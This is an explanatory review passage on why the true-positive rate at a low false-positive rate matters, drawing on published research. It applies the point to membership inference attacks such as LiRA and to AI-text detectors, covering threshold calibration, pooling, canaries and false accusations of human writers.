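A developer who audits a model by average accuracy could therefore approve one that exposes its most unusual records. Average accuracy can also lead researchers to reject a useful defence. They had dismissed some defences because attacks still succeeded against them on average, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether those attacks could confidently identify anyone. In their own early test of a defence, adding a very small amount of noise during training reduced LiRA to chance on CIFAR-10, although the noise was far too weak for differential privacy to provide a useful guarantee. That result is encouraging, but it shows only that LiRA fails, not that other attacks would.

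### What the paper asked for

The paper's results show why it recommends always reporting the full log-scale ROC curve, with the TPR at a single FPR, such as 0.001% or 0.1%, as an optional addition. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Long and colleagues has the highest TPR of the earlier attacks at 0.1% FPR, but at 0.001% it identifies no more members than the loss-threshold attack, so either figure alone would mislead readers about the attack's performance.

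Some later attacks start from the chosen FPR. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, objected that training dozens or hundreds of shadow models is infeasible when the target is a large commercial model, and that outsiders seldom know how such a model was built. In their method, the attacker picks an FPR of α and trains a single model to predict, for each record, the confidence that only a fraction α of comparable non-members would exceed. The attacker then flags any record on which the target is more confident than that. The threshold still adjusts for difficulty, but the attack needs no copies of the target. It beat the shadow-model attacks that the researchers had enough compute to run on ImageNet, but did worse than shadow-model attacks on CIFAR-10.

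Researchers on AI-text detection also adopted the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, to limit false accusations. In membership inference, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results were much less reliable when the attacker had to set the threshold using shadow models and most candidates were non-members.

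## Membership inference re-examined: unstable tails and pooled people

The 2021 tests on CIFAR-10 used 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false alarms. The threshold therefore has to be above every non-member's score, and the result is the TPR at zero false alarms. Zero false alarms among 25,000 non-members is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.015%, fifteen times the nominal figure.

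The meaning of the 0.001% results also depends on how Carlini and colleagues combined their ten runs of each attack. According to *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), Carlini and colleagues pooled the scores from different target models into one list. The threshold would then allow two false alarms among 250,000 non-member scores, which gives a 95% interval for the true FPR of about 0.0001% to 0.003%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the 250,000 scores come from only 50,000 different images. If they instead averaged ten separate TPRs, each was a TPR at zero false alarms, so a handful of images determined the thresholds in either case.

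### Thresholds an outsider could set

The 2021 study also set its thresholds from the target model's scores on known members and non-members. A developer auditing a model can do this, but an outsider who already knew the non-members would not need the attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested LiRA using only thresholds an outsider could compute.

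They trained 256 models on random halves of each dataset, so that every record was in the training data of 128 models. Each model served once as the target. For each of the other 255, the researchers found the threshold that gave the nominal FPR, then applied the median of these thresholds to the target. This leave-one-out design let them measure how results vary across 256 targets, whereas the 2021 study, by their account, took one target from each run.

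The thresholds varied much more between models at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.001% than at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a single odd image can set the threshold. Repeating the procedure with twelve sets of 256 models widened the spread further.

Errors in the FPR matter most when members are rare. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA's precision is 46% at a base rate of 1% but only 8% at a base rate of 0.1%, and both figures assume that the realised FPR equals the nominal one. The re-evaluation measured how well this assumption holds for CIFAR-10 models trained in three ways. The first group, trained with the 2021 recipe, classified 94% of unseen images correctly, but its average loss on unseen images was 71 times its loss on training images. The second group was trained with stronger measures against overfitting, which cut the ratio to 1.9 without reducing accuracy. The third group was trained with the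 same measures but started from a network pretrained on ImageNet (transfer learning), and accuracy rose to 97%.

| CIFAR-10 models | Nominal FPR | Realised FPR | TPR | Precision, 50% base rate | Precision, 10% base rate | Precision, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 recipe | 0.001% | 0.002% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 0.001% | 0.033% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
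| Less overfitting, transfer learning | 0.001% | 0.017% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| 2021 recipe | 0.1% | 0.101% | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Less overfitting | 0.1% | 0.189% | 2.83% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Less overfitting, transfer learning | 0.1% | 0.112% | 0.56% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

All entries are averages over the 256 targets, and individual targets can differ widely from the average. In the second row, the realised FPR is 33 times the nominal one, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. This combination is possible only if at least one target had an FPR above 6%, while the other 255 averaged 0.01% or less. An attacker aiming for one false claim in 100,000 would usually have come fairly close, but against that one model would have made more than 6,000 in 100,000.

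The precision columns are unstable for a simpler reason. At a TPR of 0.22%, the attack identifies about 56 of a target's 25,000 members. With no false alarms, its measured precision is 100% at any base rate. A single false alarm raises the measured FPR to 0.004% and lowers the precision at a 1% base rate to 36%. The researchers averaged these precisions over targets, so a target with a thousand false alarms has the same weight as a target with none. At a 10% base rate, their averaged precision is 91%, but precision calculated from the average TPR and FPR is 43%.

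Better training lowered LiRA's TPR more than the change of thresholds did. With thresholds set on the target itself, as in 2021, the TPR at 0.1% FPR was 10.3% for the first group of models, 2.7% for the second and 0.5% for the third. All were image classifiers of modest size. On a dataset of traffic signs, which the models learned almost perfectly, LiRA found hardly any members even with the 2021 training recipe.

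Against models trained on the 2021 recipe, the loss-threshold attack had a higher AUC than the offline version of LiRA (60% versus 56%). But at 0.1% FPR, the loss-threshold attack identified only 0.1% of members, the same as random flagging, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* therefore still reports TPR at a low FPR instead of returning to AUC, but adds the realised FPR and the precision at stated base rates.

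### Flagging the same records twice

A developer might use LiRA to list the records that most need protection. The list is useful only if retraining would produce roughly the same one. The researchers checked this with their twelve sets of CIFAR-10 models, which differed only in their random seeds. An image went on a set's list if the attack detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

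At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, two lists had on average 954 images in common, out of 2,142 on at least one, an overlap of about 45%. Each list held roughly 1,550 of the 50,000 images, so two random lists of that size would share about 48. LiRA is clearly detecting something real about the images. But only 367 images were on all twelve lists, out of 4,833 on at least one, an overlap of 7.6%. That percentage understates the lists' stability, since those 367 images make up nearly a quarter of an average list. When the researchers also compared models with different architectures and training settings, the overlap fell to 2.5%.

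Loosening the limit to 0.1% FPR increased the overlap but made the lists much longer. All twelve lists shared 2,748 images, or 15% of the 18,132 that appeared on at least one. More than a third of the dataset was therefore classed as "vulnerable" using at least one set of models.

Ranking the images gave more consistent results than applying a threshold. For each image, the researchers took the median log-likelihood ratio among models trained on it and subtracted the median among models trained without it. They then compared the top 2.24% of images in each ranking. They chose this cutoff because all twelve top groups had 368 images in common, almost the same number as before. Only 2,280 images were in at least one group, less than half as many as with the threshold. Part of the improvement must come from using a median over 128 models, whereas the threshold method accepted a single detection.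 About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some ranking stayed in the top 6%.

The researchers conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at identifying a definitive set of exposed records. They caution that the disagreement between sets is not evidence that a deployed model is safe, because an attacker targets one particular model, which may expose a record that most retrained versions would not.

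### One average, many false-positive rates

Even a perfectly measured FPR can mislead when it describes a group of people. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR of a pooled list is the mean of the individual FPRs, where a person's FPR is the chance that the attack flags them in a model trained without their record. Suppose that half the people have an FPR of 0% and the other half 0.2%. The pooled FPR is 0.1%, but no one has that rate. If everyone's TPR is 8.4% and the base rate is 1%, a flag has a precision of 100% for people in the first half and 30% for people in the second, while the pooled figures give 46%.

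LiRA produces such differences even when its likelihood ratios are exact. For one person, let the scaled confidence of models trained without their record follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let training on the record raise the mean to d. The attack flags the person if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a common threshold τ. In terms of the confidence z, the condition is

$$dz - \frac{d^2}{2} > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z > \frac{\tau}{d} + \frac{d}{2},$$

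so the person's FPR is $\Phi(-\tau/d - d/2)$. With τ = 4, it is 0.0003% for someone with d = 1, 0.23% for d = 3 and 0.012% for d = 6. People whose records barely affect the model are almost never flagged, rightly or wrongly. The highest FPRs belong to people in the middle, with a noticeable but not overwhelming effect.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma applied to the whole pool, an attacker who wants the most correct identifications for a given number of false ones should still use a common threshold. But someone accused of being in the training data cares about the FPR for their own record, which a common threshold doesn't control.

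Jälkö and colleagues propose rescaling the scores before pooling. For each person, they subtract the mean confidence of the models trained without that person's record and divide by the standard deviation. If everyone's non-member scores were normally distributed to begin with, they then follow the same normal distribution, and one threshold gives everyone the same FPR. Offline LiRA already does this. When a person's member and non-member scores have different variances, the rescaled score is no longer the best possible test and may lose some detection power.

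They trained 4,096 models to measure TPRs individually, and compared the average with the result of each way of pooling. The data were census records and CIFAR-10 images, and the FPR was 1%. Ordinary pooling overstated the average TPR, while the rescaled version came close to it even with 64 models. At an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%, the method would depend much more on whether the extreme scores follow a normal distribution, which these experiments don't establish.

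Jälkö and colleagues also found that the usual way of choosing training sets inflates the results. Researchers typically draw every training set from one fixed pool of records. If each set contains half the pool, any two sets overlap heavily, and the models differ less than they would with fresh data. A standard result in survey sampling shows that the variance is multiplied by one minus the sampled fraction, which is one half in this case. The gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, then looks 1.41 times as large as it should.

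This error affects the TPR at a low FPR far more than AUC. If a person's member and non-member scores have equal spreads and a true gap of two standard deviations, the error inflates the gap to 2.83. AUC then rises from 0.92 to 0.98, while the TPR at 0.1% FPR rises from 14% to 40%. Dividing the measured variance by the same factor corrects the error if all the variation comes from the choice of training records. Some of it comes from random initialisation and the order of training, so this correction can go too far, as it did on the census data when the sampled fraction was large. Separating the two sources of variation gave better estimates, but it requires training models at several sampling fractions.

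### The most exposed record

An average can also hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if a certain person is in the training data and 0 otherwise, and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset of |D| records, any attack's TPR exceeds its FPR by at most 1/|D|. With 50,000 records, the TPR at 0.1% FPR is at most 0.102%, so the defence looks almost perfectly private. Adding more protected records makes it look even more private, although the one person is just as exposed as before.

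They then looked for the same effect in ordinary training. With 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, they could set a separate threshold for each image and measure TPR and FPR image by image. At 0.1% FPR, the usual evaluation over all images gave a TPR of about 4%, while the TPR for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or strange, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

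Aerni and colleagues keep the TPR at a low FPR but want researchers to measure it for the most exposed record. This brings the metric closer to differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. Differential privacy bounds the ratio of TPR to FPR for every record, so an average over a dataset can't test that bound.

Measuring the TPR for a single record requires training many models, because each model yields only one score for that record. Even 20,000 models provide only about 10,000 non-member scores per image, which allows ten false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues therefore propose using canaries, artificial records that are about as exposed as the worst real one. They inserted 500 mislabelled images at random into the training data of 64 models and pooled the scores, including around 16,000 from non-members.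 The results closely matched those for the most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

Canaries have to suit the defence being tested. For example, a defence that ignores labels during most of its training won't memorise a wrong label, so mislabelled images would make it look safer than it is. Aerni and colleagues adapted canaries and attacks to each of five published or well-known defences, and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations had. Pooling canaries' scores still doesn't hold every canary to the same FPR, but canaries of the same kind should differ less than people do.

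For large language models, such shortcuts are almost unavoidable. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that the membership game as defined requires a new model for every guess, which is too many models to estimate a TPR at a low FPR. At an FPR of 0.01%, a tester needs 150,000 non-member scores to expect 15 false alarms, and so at least 150,000 models if each provides one score. With 1,000 canaries, each present in half the models, about 300 models are enough, although scores from the same model are not fully independent. Rossi and colleagues trained 484 versions of Pythia 1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, as a reference for testing methods that need less computation. Even for CIFAR-10, the Catalan researchers needed 29 hours for 256 models, compared with seven minutes for one.

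A low TPR on a language model may also mean only that the attack was weak. Standard LiRA reduces a passage to a single loss, which ignores how the losses on successive tokens (words or pieces of words) vary together. At an FPR of 0.01%, it found barely more members than random flagging would. When Rossi and colleagues modelled the correlations between tokens, the attack found up to 87.5 times as many. They defend using low FPRs by arguing that a training method leaks private information if an attack can reliably expose even a small group of vulnerable people.

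### What counts as low

Papers differ widely in what they count as a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues went as low as 0.001%, while Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, an attack that probes a model's internal activations, report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, a thousand times higher. Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Fueled by Few-Short Learning to Detect Privacy Leakage*, object that what a low FPR means also depends on the size of the test set. An FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms among the 25,000 non-members of CIFAR-10, but none in their own tests, which had 15 members and 15 non-members. They also worry that small percentages make readers overlook real people, since a TPR of 2.2% on CIFAR-10 amounts to 550 identified records.

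Their replacement, Log-MIA, fixes the number of false alarms instead of the rate. One version allows none, and the other allows the natural logarithm of the test set's size, rounded up. The score is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{TP}+1)}{\ln(P+1)},$$

where TP is the number of members identified and P the number tested. On CIFAR-10 with no false alarms, one identified member gives 0.07 and LiRA's 550 give 0.62. Small leaks become visible, but large differences shrink. An earlier attack that identified about 25 members scores 0.32, half as much as LiRA with 22 times as many.

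Counting false alarms doesn't make test sets of different sizes comparable either. The second version allows 11 false alarms on CIFAR-10, an FPR of 0.04%, and four in the 30-record tests, an FPR of 27%. Random guessing scores well under such a generous limit. With 15 members and 15 non-members in random order, the expected score is 0.18 with no false alarms and 0.59 with four. Jiménez-López and colleagues tested attacks on 30 records, and the best scored up to 0.19 and 0.60. They classify 0.58 or more in the second version as severe leakage, so the average score from random guessing would count as severe. Their objection to unexplained percentages is fair, but publishing the number of false alarms beside the FPR would answer it without a new scale.

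Another option is the partial AUC, which averages the TPR over all FPRs from zero up to a limit α:

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\text{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

The imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has a partial AUC of 0.15% with α = 0.1%. That is three times the value for random flagging, whereas its TPR at exactly 0.1% FPR is only twice chance. The average gives more weight to detection at the strictest thresholds and depends less on one arbitrary point of the curve. But no attacker operates at an average of thresholds, so a partial AUC doesn't give the share of members anyone would catch. It is also still based on little data, since with 25,000 non-members and α = 0.1%, it depends on the 25 non-members that score highest.

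Precision at a stated base rate comes closest to what an accuser or an accused person needs to know. In their review of membership inference, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) call an attack reliable if its precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset they reviewed, 16 met this standard. All three also worked on the LiRA re-evaluation, so their review does not independently confirm it.

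Jebreel and colleagues' test is equivalent to requiring a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, so the verdict depends on which FPR a paper happened to report. On CIFAR-10, LiRA passes with a TPR of 2.2% at 0.001% FPR, but it would fail at 0.1% FPR, where its TPR of 8.4% would give a precision of 90%. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, they used the result at 0.1% FPR, and LiRA failed with a precision of 82%. Precision also doesn't measure how many members an attack finds, and one attack on handwritten digits passed after identifying a single member.

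## AI-text detection: limiting false accusations

An AI-text detector produces a false positive when it attributes a person's writing to a language model. False positives in membership inference mainly make the attacker's findings less reliable, but in text detection they can lead a university to charge an honest student with cheating. Few writers can prove afterwards how they wrote a text.

*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) gives an example of how casually an accusation can start. An instructor at Texas A&M University suspected students of using ChatGPT for their final assignments, pasted their answers into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them.

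### What the detectors score

Some detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers fine-tune a language model on texts labelled "human" or "AI", and it learns to output a score for new texts. RADAR is a classifier of this kind whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model. Other detectors, called zero-shot, need no labelled texts. They run a passage through a language model and measure how predictable its words are. The simplest such score is the average log-probability of the passage's T tokens:

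$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Language models tend to pick probable words, so a model usually assigns higher probability to their texts than to human ones. LogRank uses each token's rank in the model's predictions instead of its probability, and GLTR combines both with the model's uncertainty. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with plausible alternatives at the same position. Binoculars compares how improbable the text is under one model with a similar measure computed from two related models.

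These scores measure style, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. Someone who writes in plain, common phrases will get high scores on many essays, so false positives are likely to affect the same people repeatedly.

### How the limit reached text detection

In their 2023 survey, Tang and colleagues adapted the argument about attacks A and B from membership inference to two detectors that are both right 50.5% of the time. They asked researchers to report the TPR at a low FPR, a practice they credited to computer security. They also raised a fairness concern that detectors in schools might wrongly flag people who write unusual text, such as non-native speakers.

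Also in 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested detectors at an FPR of 1%. Later papers, including Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cite them for that limit. Dugan and colleagues chose a looser limit for RAID, their 2024 benchmark of about six million texts. According to Li and Wan's *Who Writes What* (2025), RAID sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of human texts, then measures how many AI texts the detector catches.

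An honest student who hands in ten essays a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false accusation at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about a 40% chance at 5%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the detector keeps flagging the same students, fewer students are accused, but each of them is accused more often.

### An AUC of 0.89 with few detections

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on seven kinds of writing, including question answering, peer reviews and program code. Three of these kinds also had Spanish, French and Chinese versions. For each kind, they took 500 human texts and 100 texts from each of four language models, using datasets that the detectors' developers had not used to train or test them.

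On one task, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught fewer than 20% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%. That is a poor result, but not a freak one. If the scores of human and AI texts were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.89 would correspond to a TPR of only 28%. Over the whole dataset, the results were:

| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
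| Binoculars | 0.85 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| LogRank | 0.78 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| Wild | 0.68 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| PHD | 0.68 | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| RADAR | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| T5Sentinel | 0.52 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

At RAID's false-positive limit of 5%, LogRank catches twice as many AI texts as Wild, a trained classifier, but at 1% it catches slightly fewer. Binoculars' detection rate falls much less than LogRank's when the limit tightens, and its flags become more reliable. If one essay in ten is AI-written, 87% of the essays Binoculars flags at the 1% limit are AI-written, compared with 60% at 5%.

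Tufts and colleagues also measured the correlation between AUC and TPR at each FPR. It was highest at FPRs between 40% and 60%, which no school would accept, and fell to about 0.75 at the low end. In *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), Fast-DetectGPT and a RoBERTa classifier both had an AUC of 0.80 on texts from an older GPT model, but at 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT caught 65% of the AI texts and the classifier caught 20%.

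The figures from Tufts and colleagues could overstate how well the detectors perform. In the scientific-abstract task, the human texts averaged 2,082 tokens and the AI texts 428. Tufts and colleagues expected the extra length to make human texts easier to recognise, which lowers the threshold for a given FPR. A teacher comparing essays of similar length would not have this advantage.

### Why a threshold of 0.5 means nothing

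A user who downloads a detector with scores between 0 and 1 may well treat 0.5 as the natural dividing line. Dugan and colleagues measured what would then happen to the human texts in RAID, and Li and Wan reprint the results:

| Detector | FPR at 0.25 | FPR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.75 | FPR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
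| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% |
| RADAR | 7.48% | 3.48% | 2.17% | 1.23% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR wrongly flags nearly every human writer, Fast-DetectGPT almost one in four, and Binoculars none. The detectors score text on different scales, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of AI authorship. GLTR goes from flagging almost everyone to almost no one as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so its performance at 0.5 is a poor measure of how well it separates human from AI text.

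The 0.00% false-positive rate for Binoculars is no more informative, because a threshold that flags no text would give the same figure. A user also needs to know how many AI texts Binoculars catches at the threshold it used.

Choosing a threshold from data can work just as badly if the choice gives much weight to catching AI texts and little to avoiding false accusations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set thresholds on separate validation texts and then reported the F1 score. One of their baselines, which averages the ranks of the tokens, got a respectable F1 of 81% on texts from a Cohere model. It caught 99.9% of the AI texts, but its precision was only 67%, the same as the share of AI texts in the data, so it must have flagged nearly every human text too. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught no AI texts.

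### Thresholds from the test texts and from other texts

Tufts and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using the same 500 human texts per task that they used for testing. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it fixes the rate at 1% on those texts, so it doesn't show how many false accusations a threshold chosen beforehand would cause.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose their thresholds on a validation set and kept them fixed for the test. That set held 5% of about 12,900 human texts from RAID, or roughly 645, so about six human texts determined the 1% threshold. By the earlier Beta calculation, the true FPR could be from about 0.3% to 1.8%, even on new texts from the same source.

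Shill and Nandi measured the realised FPR on samples from RAID and from DetectRL, another 2024 benchmark, with 1,440 human texts each. They split the unaltered human texts of each sample in half, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on one half and counted false positives in the other. Against a target of 1%, the thresholds flagged an average of 1.1% of the held-out human texts in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL across nine detectors. Only about seven of the human texts used to set each detector's threshold score above it, so a single detector's rate could easily be half or nearly twice the target.

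The held-out check shows only that the thresholds worked on more texts of the same kind. They may not work on other kinds, a problem that also arises when jailbreak detectors are used on real chatbot traffic.

DetectRL's original evaluation would have hidden such a failure. According to Shill and Nandi, DetectRL chose the threshold that maximised TPR minus FPR on the test set, and refitted it for every test condition. If a change in the texts raises the scores of human writing, the refitted threshold rises too, so the results don't show the extra false accusations that a fixed threshold would produce.

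### When a person writes and a model rewords

Many people now write a draft and ask a language model to improve the wording. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark to test how detectors handle such texts. They collected 600 each of human-written news articles, stories and web texts, all 150 to 500 words long. Four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters produced three versions of each: a new text on the same topic, a rewording of the human text and a rewording of the model's own new text.

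This design separates two things that an ordinary benchmark mixes together, the origin of the content and the origin of the wording. Perrone and Romano computed results separately for each combination of text collection and model, with the threshold set by the same 600 human texts. A 1% FPR therefore allows six false positives. The averages were:

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR: AI text | TPR at 1% FPR: AI text, reworded by AI | TPR at 1% FPR: human text, reworded by AI | AUC: AI text | AUC: human text, reworded by AI |
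|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% | 0.990 | 0.874 |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% | 0.983 | 0.666 |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% | 0.913 | 0.596 |

Two older classifiers in the test stayed below 3% on every kind of text.

Fast-DetectGPT's TPR falls by 60 percentage points on reworded human texts, although its AUC of 0.87 might suggest that it still performs fairly well. A second pass through the same model lowers its TPR by only 13 points, so AI rewording alone does not make a text hard to detect.

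The detectors may be responding partly to how heavily a text was edited, and not only to who had the ideas. The models changed the human texts more than they changed their own. Perrone and Romano measured the edits needed to turn each original into its reworded version, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for AI texts. They point out that their design can't fully separate the effect of origin from the effect of heavier editing.

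The table counts reworded human texts as positives, so 30.8% looks like a low detection rate. But if a policy allows students to polish their own writing with AI, flagging these texts is a false accusation, and 30.8% is a false-positive rate about thirty times the nominal 1%. Tufts and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2024, when their detectors did worse on reworded human texts, and they asked whether a detector should flag such texts at all.

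Shill and Nandi treat human texts paraphrased by a model as human-written, so they count any that a detector flags as false positives. In their tests, Binoculars flagged 14% of these texts and Fast-DetectGPT up to 20%, depending on which language model it used. Binoculars flagged almost the same share in ARB, 15%, with a different paraphraser and different texts, but ARB reports this as a TPR rather than an FPR.

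### How much AI makes an AI text

Real co-writing involves more than a single rewording. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to write essays and scientific texts in an editor with a built-in AI assistant. The editor logged every edit, prompt and AI suggestion, so the researchers knew where each word came from. They removed texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, which left 362, including 95 written with the assistant switched off. On average, about half of a text came from AI.

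Dycke and colleagues then kept the texts fixed and changed the definition of "AI text". Under the simplest definition, a document is AI-written if at least half of its tokens come from a model. By that standard, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram had FPRs of 11.5% and 15.5%. The published scores imply that 148 documents counted as human, so GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 of them and Pangram 23.

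Some of those 40 or so verdicts may be defensible. Both products can label a text "mixed", but the evaluation allowed only "human" or "AI" and counted "mixed" as "AI". If 40% of an essay came from a model and the detector correctly called it mixed, the evaluation recorded a false positive.

The FPR rises much further when the definition follows a university's rules. One version judged each sentence separately and allowed AI sentences if the writer had only asked for help with language. A small language model classified the prompts, and it agreed well with two human annotators. GPTZero's FPR was 18.1% when every mostly AI-written sentence counted as AI, but 54.3% when help with language was allowed. Pangram's rose from 33.5% to 60.1%. Most of the increase comes from relabelling correct detections as false accusations. GPTZero's sentence-level rates may also be somewhat too high, because the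 researchers counted it as wrong whenever it declined to judge a sentence.

The eight open detectors did far worse on whole documents. Seven flagged at least 96% of human-written documents, and most had exactly the F1 that a user would get by flagging everything. LogRank's scores contained useful information, with an AUC of 0.83 on the same task, but nearly all of it was lost at the threshold used, where the FPR was 98.6%.

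The FPR also depends on the share of AI words required for a text to count as AI. Dycke and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 90% for a detector based on average log-probability, and found that the FPR fell as the share rose. This is odd if the score threshold stayed fixed, because a stricter definition moves partly AI-written texts into the human group, and these ought to score higher than purely human texts, which would raise the FPR. The score threshold may have changed along with the definition. An FPR for co-written texts is hard to interpret unless the paper states both the score threshold and the required share of AI words.

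### Changing the human texts as well

Researchers often test a detector's robustness by altering AI texts and comparing them with unaltered human texts. But grammar checkers, formatting and copying between programs also change human texts before they reach a reader, so Shill and Nandi applied every alteration to both groups. They used eleven kinds of alteration on RAID and seven on DetectRL, and kept each detector's threshold at the value set on the unaltered human texts.

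One alteration changes the characters that a detector processes but not how the text looks to a reader. Altering only the AI texts from RAID in this way raised the AUC of the detector based on average log-probability from 0.75 to nearly 1.00, and its TPR at the 1% threshold from 21% to 95%. By both measures, the alteration appears to make AI texts easier to catch.

But the same detector also flagged 98% of the altered human texts. When both the human and AI texts were altered, its AUC was only 0.58, as the alteration had moved human scores further towards "AI" than it moved AI scores. LogRank flagged 81% of the altered human texts and Binoculars 62%. On DetectRL, LogRank and the detector based on average log-probability each flagged all of the altered human texts.

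Reporting the TPR at 1% FPR did not protect against this, because the 1% was measured on unaltered human texts. Across the two collections, Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration. Altering only the AI texts raised the AUC in 39 of them, and 31 of these increases were statistically significant. When they altered the human texts too, no significant increase remained.

A detector that performs better on unaltered text may falsely flag more human text that has been altered. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts from RAID when it used a small language model. With the larger models its developers recommend, it separated unaltered texts slightly better but flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts.

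These are worst cases, because the alteration ran through the whole document and an honest writer's essay would rarely contain so much of it. Everyday differences (typing errors, variant spellings and extra paragraph breaks) left the FPR between 0% and 2% for every detector. Cleaning the text before scoring reversed the effect of the invisible alteration, bringing the worst FPR on RAID from 98.5% back to 1.0% with the threshold unchanged. However, a more aggressive cleaning table raised the FPR on ordinary human texts for four of the nine detectors, so a user who adds a cleaning step should recheck the threshold.

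Short text is a more common problem. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's TPR rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's failure was less harmful, since its FPR stayed at 1% while its TPR fell from 72% to 32%. A school that sets a threshold on full essays and then applies it to short exam answers could therefore falsely accuse most honest students if it uses RADAR, or miss most of the cheating if it uses Fast-DetectGPT.

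### Human texts that are not human

A threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the highest-scoring texts labelled as human, so it is very sensitive to wrong labels. Shill and Nandi found many such errors in two of DetectRL's ready-made data splits. In one evaluation set, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human were machine-written, as were 10,847 of 32,574 in the corresponding training set. They traced the affected records to the source collection, where the labels were correct, and drew their own sample from it.

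A third of the texts labelled human were thus AI texts. On such a split, a perfect detector, which scores every AI text above every human one, would still have an AUC of 0.83. But keeping its measured FPR at 1% would require a threshold above the scores of 97% of the mislabelled AI texts, so its TPR would be about 3%. If only 2% of the human labels were wrong, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.99 and a TPR of 50% at that FPR.

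Finding text that is reliably human is getting harder as language models write more of the web. Tufts and colleagues therefore limited their scientific abstracts to those from 2020 or earlier, and warned that some of their other web texts might not be entirely human. Older texts are safer as negatives, but they may differ from what people write today.

### Non-native writers

Even with correct labels and a well-measured threshold, an FPR of 1% is an average over writers, so the rate can be higher for some groups. The best-known warning about this is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. According to Shill and Nandi's summary, detectors in that study wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

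If non-native writers wrote 5% of the calibration texts, a detector could flag 20% of those texts and no others and still have an overall FPR of 1%. If they wrote none of the calibration texts, the 1% FPR does not limit how many of their texts the detector will flag.

Detectors that score predictability probably put non-native speakers at risk of false accusations because their writing is more predictable. A limited vocabulary and familiar phrases raise a text's average log-probability and make it look machine-generated. Tang and colleagues attributed the risk to unusual writing, but unusual wording lowers the average log-probability and makes a text look more human. Trained classifiers may behave differently, since their scores depend on the human texts they learned from.

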